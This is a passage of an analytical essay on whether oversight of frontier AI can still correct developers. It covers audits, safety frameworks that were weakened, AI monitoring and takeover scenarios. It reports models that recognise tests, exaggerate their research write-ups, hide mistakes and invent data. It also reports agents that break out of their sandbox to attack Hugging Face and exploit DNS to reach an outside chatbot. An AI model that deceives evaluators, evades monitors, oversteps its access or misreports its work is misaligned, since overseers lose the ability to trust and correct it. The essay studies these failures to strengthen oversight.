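A company that wanted to hide something important might therefore pass any audit that was possible when Brundage and colleagues wrote. A bank or government that understood the levels would know this, but one that saw only the word "audited" might mistake a first-level audit for a fourth-level one. Labeling each audit with its level would reduce false assurance even before the audits improved.

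Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine how a company uses its models internally, protects them from theft and makes safety decisions, as well as the models it sells. Auditors would have access to records, training processes and staff. These audits would cover the testing in which the Hugging Face incident began. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change, since a model update can make a finding out of date within days. Without such a rule, a yearly audit like the one in Illinois could be misleading for most of the year.

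Companies worry about giving outsiders access to valuable secrets. Brundage and colleagues answer that financial auditors and potential buyers of a company already see sensitive information under strict terms, and that an auditor could examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises. Brundage and colleagues worry more that audits will become a box-ticking exercise. To prevent this, they propose a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation, and they urge research into other ways of paying auditors, of which Gujarat's central pool is one example.

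Even with deeper access, tests of a model may become less informative as models become more capable. An auditor who finds that a developer has ignored its own framework would also still need someone else to make the developer comply. Audits in Illinois begin in 2028, and their value will depend on how much auditors are allowed to see and what state officials do with the first bad report.

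## How oversight of frontier AI could lose its power to correct

Officials who enforce the new AI laws will depend on the developers' tests, records and published promises. These could become much less useful even as the reports keep arriving. Models might behave well only in tests, or developers might limit what outsiders see and rewrite their promises when they become inconvenient. AI might both write and review the evidence. Switching the systems off might also become too disruptive, whatever the evidence showed. Events in 2025 and 2026 gave some support to each possibility, but in the same period OpenAI halted training and shelved a finished model.

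### Models that recognise a test

Developers decide whether to release a model partly by observing how it behaves in staged situations. A model that can tell these from real situations may behave better in tests than in use. Training that rewards good conduct in test-like situations could teach a model to behave well only in those situations, even without a plan to deceive anyone.

Suppose that one model in five is dangerous, that safe models always pass, and that a test catches 80% of dangerous models that don't recognise it but only 10% of those that do. If no model recognises the test, a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 5%. If every dangerous model recognises it, the chance falls only to about 18%. The developer would publish the same pass rate for safe models in both cases.

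In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people. How this recognition affects their conduct is less clear. When Anthropic suppressed it in one of its 2025 models, the model misbehaved only somewhat more often. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) found that a model's vocabulary broadened slightly more when it was told that researchers were monitoring it than when it was told it merely had an audience. This change in style is weak evidence about whether a model would do something harmful, such as steal a password.

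OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that when staff tried out a model built for very long tasks in real use, they found kinds of misconduct that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. The missed misconduct need not mean that the model recognized it was being tested, because a model that works for longer also has more chances to do something unwanted.

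Tests are still useful, however. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of what its alignment tests showed, so that model did not hide all of its faults. But to estimate how many faults tests miss, a developer has to compare test results with a model's behavior in ordinary use, and outsiders seldom have the records for that.

### Evidence that the developer controls

An outside evaluator needs access to the model, time to study it and freedom to publish the results, and usually gets all three by agreement with the developer. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for assessments that had once taken months. That August METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, noted in its published assessment of GPT-5 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had required approval of the text, which it said was not true of its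 other reports. METR had given up some independence in exchange for unusually sensitive information.

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found that outside checks mostly covered particular technical claims, such as whether a model could help with a cyberattack. They found little evidence that anyone independent was checking how a company made its safety decisions or whether it followed its own framework. The checks also largely left out the risks of using a model inside the company before release.

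Evaluators achieved more in 2026. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, each published an independent report on the July break-in at Hugging Face. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the assessment's main estimate, that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. A company with complete control over its evaluators would probably not have publicised that finding. But Anthropic redacted part of the report, which Mowshowitz regretted, and readers could not judge whether the missing material mattered.

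Developers also decide which of their own accidents to disclose. In September 2026 OpenAI published six incidents, including one in which a model searched for other people's leaked passkeys to online services and then made up earnings data. Under its new procedure, any employee can propose a case for publication. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but complex cases have no such deadline (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no common disclosure standard.

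The incidents were embarrassing, which suggests that OpenAI was not publishing only what suited it. Still, nobody outside the company can compare the six it published with the number that staff proposed or the number that nobody noticed. An outside body with a right to see every proposal, including the rejected ones, could make the first comparison. The Hugging Face break-in could be checked against the victim's own logs, but misconduct that stays inside a developer's systems leaves no outside record.

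### Commitments that change as they begin to bind

A safety framework restrains a developer only if its rules remain in force when they become burdensome to follow. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025. Nine included conditions for halting a release, and eight included conditions for halting development. Two of those eight companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have since changed their positions on halting development.

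| Version | Rule on stopping |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pause training if a model's abilities outrun the required safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No general promise to pause alone; delay if Anthropic leads the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Release only models rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards; stop developing any rated "critical" |
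| OpenAI, April 2025 | Require safeguards before releasing a "High" capability model and during development of a "Critical" one; may relax requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | A separate document for legal compliance, mainly covering models already released |

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, tied each level of dangerous ability to a level of protection. In May 2025 the company narrowed the security standard for the next level, so that protections no longer had to withstand theft by some employees with access to the relevant systems. Days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. One would expect this timing if the rule had begun to constrain the company. But Anthropic also applied the higher level's protections to Claude Opus 4 before establishing that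 the model needed them, as a working framework should lead it to do.

Anthropic made the larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also argued that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no single company could meet some of the highest security requirements. It replaced the promise with regular risk reports, some of them subject to outside review.

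These reasons are credible. If a careful company stops and a careless one overtakes it, the public may be less safe. But the competition in 2026 was predictable, and a promise to pause was worth making in 2023 only because pausing would require a sacrifice. When OpenAI announced its own pause in August 2026, Anthropic said that its commitment to safe scaling had not changed and that its guardrails prevented the misconduct that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

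#### OpenAI

OpenAI's framework began as a 27-page proposal to score each model's risk in several categories, as Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported. The 2025 version dropped persuasion as a category, which OpenAI said it would handle through other policies. It also added the clause about rivals. OpenAI promised to use that clause only after confirming that the risks had changed, to announce its use publicly, and to keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

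Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its duties in California and the European Union. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal ones that might evade oversight. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned over OpenAI's corporate restructuring, calls the new framework a watered-down version of the older one. For example, it omits the older framework's provision for halting development of a model that reaches a critical level of ability.

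California can penalize a company for breaking the framework it published to comply with SB 53, but OpenAI may owe nothing for breaking a promise that appears only in its older, stricter framework. A law that enforces whatever a company promises therefore gives the company a reason to promise less. OpenAI could answer that a legal document should contain legal duties, and that it kept the older framework in force too.

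Under that framework, OpenAI had planned to specify safeguards for "Critical" models before any model reached that level. On August 7, 2026, it determined that Astra, then in development, might have reached that level in cybersecurity, but it had not yet written the safeguards. OpenAI paused some of the work and announced that it would revise the framework. It restarted its largest training run on August 28, according to Not For Private Gain, which noted in September that the revision had still not appeared. OpenAI had some discretion because its finding was preliminary, and a preliminary finding need not trigger the same halt as a settled one.

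Revising a framework is weak evidence of bad faith, because one written in 2023 was bound to need changes. OpenAI's August changes mostly added controls, including stricter isolation and monitoring during training. A fairer test would apply the old version to each new decision. If the old version would have required the company to stop and the new one doesn't, the revision has removed a constraint, whatever the reason for it. Anyone with a copy of each version and its date could run this test, provided the company also published the facts that each rule depended on.

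### AI that writes the evidence and AI that reviews it

When AI does more of a laboratory's research, it also writes more of the material that managers and auditors read, and that material can mislead them. In an experiment described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The models' write-ups overstated their results.

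Epoch AI could detect the exaggeration because it had a human result for comparison and measured the gains itself. A manager who asks for a method that nobody has invented has no such result to compare against. The experiment covered only one research problem, and two newer models that already knew of the method did better, so the 15% figure does not establish a lasting limit on ability. But models that are better at research will not necessarily write more honest reports. According to Fried and Sabin, OpenAI found models trying to hide mistakes and inventing missing historical data during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol.

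The natural response is to have other AI systems check the work, and OpenAI now does this on a large scale. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine what the model did and the reasoning available. The system should alert staff within 30 minutes. If it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. It also expected that models would soon do most of its security work.

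A second AI system is a weaker check if it shares the first one's blind spots, just as repeated examinations of Madoff added little when the examiners shared a weakness. The investigators also rely partly on a model's written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, some of it from Anthropic, showing that such reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives a model's behaviour. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning.

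In an incident on September 20, 2026, automated monitoring caught a problem quickly, but staff took much longer to decide to stop the work. A model that OpenAI was training found a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to look three minutes later, but staff did not stop the work for about two and a half hours, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

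OpenAI has since described a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This is useful, but stopping the work in September took more than 200 times as long. A faster control will help only if people understand enough to know when to give the order and are willing to give it. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would test that understanding. Planting known errors in AI-written research and counting how many are caught would test the reviewers, whether human or AI.

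### When stopping costs too much

Even perfect evidence has no effect if acting on it is too expensive. Suppose a halt would remove a 1% chance of $10 billion in damage, which makes it worth $100 million. If each day of the halt costs $5 million, it is worthwhile for up to 20 days. Once hospitals, banks and ministries rely on the system and each day costs $50 million, it is worthwhile for only two. The developer may end the halt even sooner, because it bears much of the cost while others would suffer much of the damage.

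#### Christiano's two failures

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes how a society might lose control without noticing. In his scenario, AI trained by trial and error becomes very good at improving whatever people can measure. But reported crime is easier to measure than safety, and profit is easier to measure than a company's value to its customers. At first the measure and the goal improve together, and people correct the measure when the two diverge. As the systems grow more capable, they find ways to raise the score that people can't see through. A police force might reduce complaints by hiding its failures, which would make citizens feel safer even though they weren't.

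In Christiano's account, regulators would spot some of this and write better rules, but the systems would then work around those too. Eventually, an economy of systems pursuing simple goals would oppose efforts to fix the problem. There might be no day when everyone agreed that control had been lost.

Christiano's second failure is more sudden. Training might produce some systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well because doing so gains them more influence. If society came to depend on many such systems, a war or natural disaster could cause several to fail or defect together, and people might then be unable to recover. People would make repairs after smaller, earlier accidents, but these might remove only the systems that misbehaved early and openly.

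The economist Robin Hanson objected that people have always employed agents who know more than they do, from lawyers to fund managers. Economists who study such relationships find that employers lose some money to their agents, but not that cleverer agents lead to disaster. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed that research in 2020 and concluded that it did not settle the dispute, because its models rarely include agents far more capable than their employers and usually assume that somebody can enforce the contract. Hanson's comparison is reassuring where courts and rival advisers can still expose a bad agent, but less so where the courts' experts and the rival advisers are all AI systems with similar faults.

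#### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence even without a hostile AI. Governments and markets serve people partly because states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. People who can refuse to work, pay taxes or obey have influence between elections too. If AI does the work and the taxes come from AI companies, the state can neglect its citizens, as some governments that live on oil revenue do.

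Kulveit and colleagues also argue that losses in one area make losses elsewhere harder to resist. Companies that need few workers could spend their profits on lobbying for lighter rules, and AI-produced media could persuade voters that the rules were unnecessary. A state that tried to slow down might fall behind its rivals. Citizens might still vote and regulators might still publish, but with less and less effect.

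Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubted that this would happen if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its user intended. People who owned companies or held votes could then ask their AI advisers how to protect their interests and have them do it. He worried more about a small group using AI to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues answered that good advice would not remove the competition. An owner might understand that handing over decisions was risky and still do it, because owners who refused would lose to those who didn't.

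Greenblatt's objection works best where people can act together on the advice they receive. It doesn't help citizens who own nothing and whose labour nobody needs, and it assumes that alignment has been solved, which OpenAI's failed alignment tests show it has not. However, Kulveit and colleagues describe a long process in which people might intervene at many points, and they don't measure how fast people are losing influence.

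#### What 2026 adds

Rivalry already affects decisions. OpenAI argues that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026), and Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its promise to pause. Safety can also be a reason to continue. Pachocki, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly was the need for defences against other AI, though he called racing forward at all costs absurd.

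There are early signs of dependence in government and business. The US government would have to enforce any national order to stop, and the Pentagon has a contract with OpenAI. Two directors who have joined OpenAI's boards since the restructuring run companies that are large OpenAI customers. These ties are far weaker than the dependence Christiano and Kulveit described, in which people rely on the systems too much to switch them off. OpenAI switched off some of its systems in 2026, but these were mostly models in training, which no hospital or bank relied on yet. Halting a model already in wide use would be much harder.

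### OpenAI's corrections in 2026

OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models more than once that year. In August it announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. After the incident on September 20, it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, found the cause, and added two independent layers of blocking. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, training now runs without live internet access, and a model goes through a safety review before it moves from research to staff use and again before release.

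On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Someone reported what testing had found, and leaders with the authority to act gave up a finished product. This is hard to reconcile with a claim that oversight inside the company had become ritual. The loss was limited, however, because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

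The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Nimrod had a safety case too, so the value of the documents OpenAI proposes will depend on whether their readers look for reasons to reject the argument and can stop the run if they find one.

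OpenAI's conduct earlier in the summer was much less impressive, even though it had the authority to stop at every point. Its agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised internal board since May 12, and a team noticed some of this in May but did not understand its significance. On June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. The agents crashed a server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. About 700 agents then took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

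The long halts came only after July 21, when OpenAI disclosed that its models were behind the break-in that Hugging Face had already made public. By the time of the September halt, two state attorneys general were investigating. OpenAI probably became stricter both because it finally understood the danger and because it expected outsiders to punish another failure. If that expectation did contribute, outside oversight had some corrective power even though no official had ordered anything. The expectation can fade, and comparing how quickly OpenAI stops after similar alerts in later years would show whether it has.

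### Could an outside body have compelled them?

The strongest existing power over OpenAI's releases belongs to the Safety and Security Committee, which is only partly outside the company. It is a committee of the board of the non-profit that controls OpenAI. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions. Directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security, and the committee can require safeguards and halt a release.

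The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally asked for a delay twice and had met no resistance. So it could probably have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra if the managers had wanted to go ahead. But as of September 2026, every member of the non-profit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and the group Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. The document that defines the committee's powers is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee could also have halted a training run.

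Government bodies were in a weaker position. The attorneys general could presumably go to court if OpenAI broke the restructuring agreement, but a lawsuit would take far longer than a training run. California's SB 53 provides for fines but gives officials no right to test a model. The European Commission's AI Office might have kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the European market, but lawyers dispute its power over unreleased models. All of these bodies would also have needed to learn of the problems first, and it was OpenAI's own monitors that detected the September incident and its own staff who ran the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

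Apparently, no government body could have forced the September halt in time, and only the non-profit's committee had clear power to block the release. OpenAI itself has asked for stronger rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports evaluations by public institutions before release. These evaluations would give officials their own evidence about a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, but they would come too late for an incident like the one during training on September 20. Officials would therefore also need prompt access to the monitors' alerts and the authority to order a halt.
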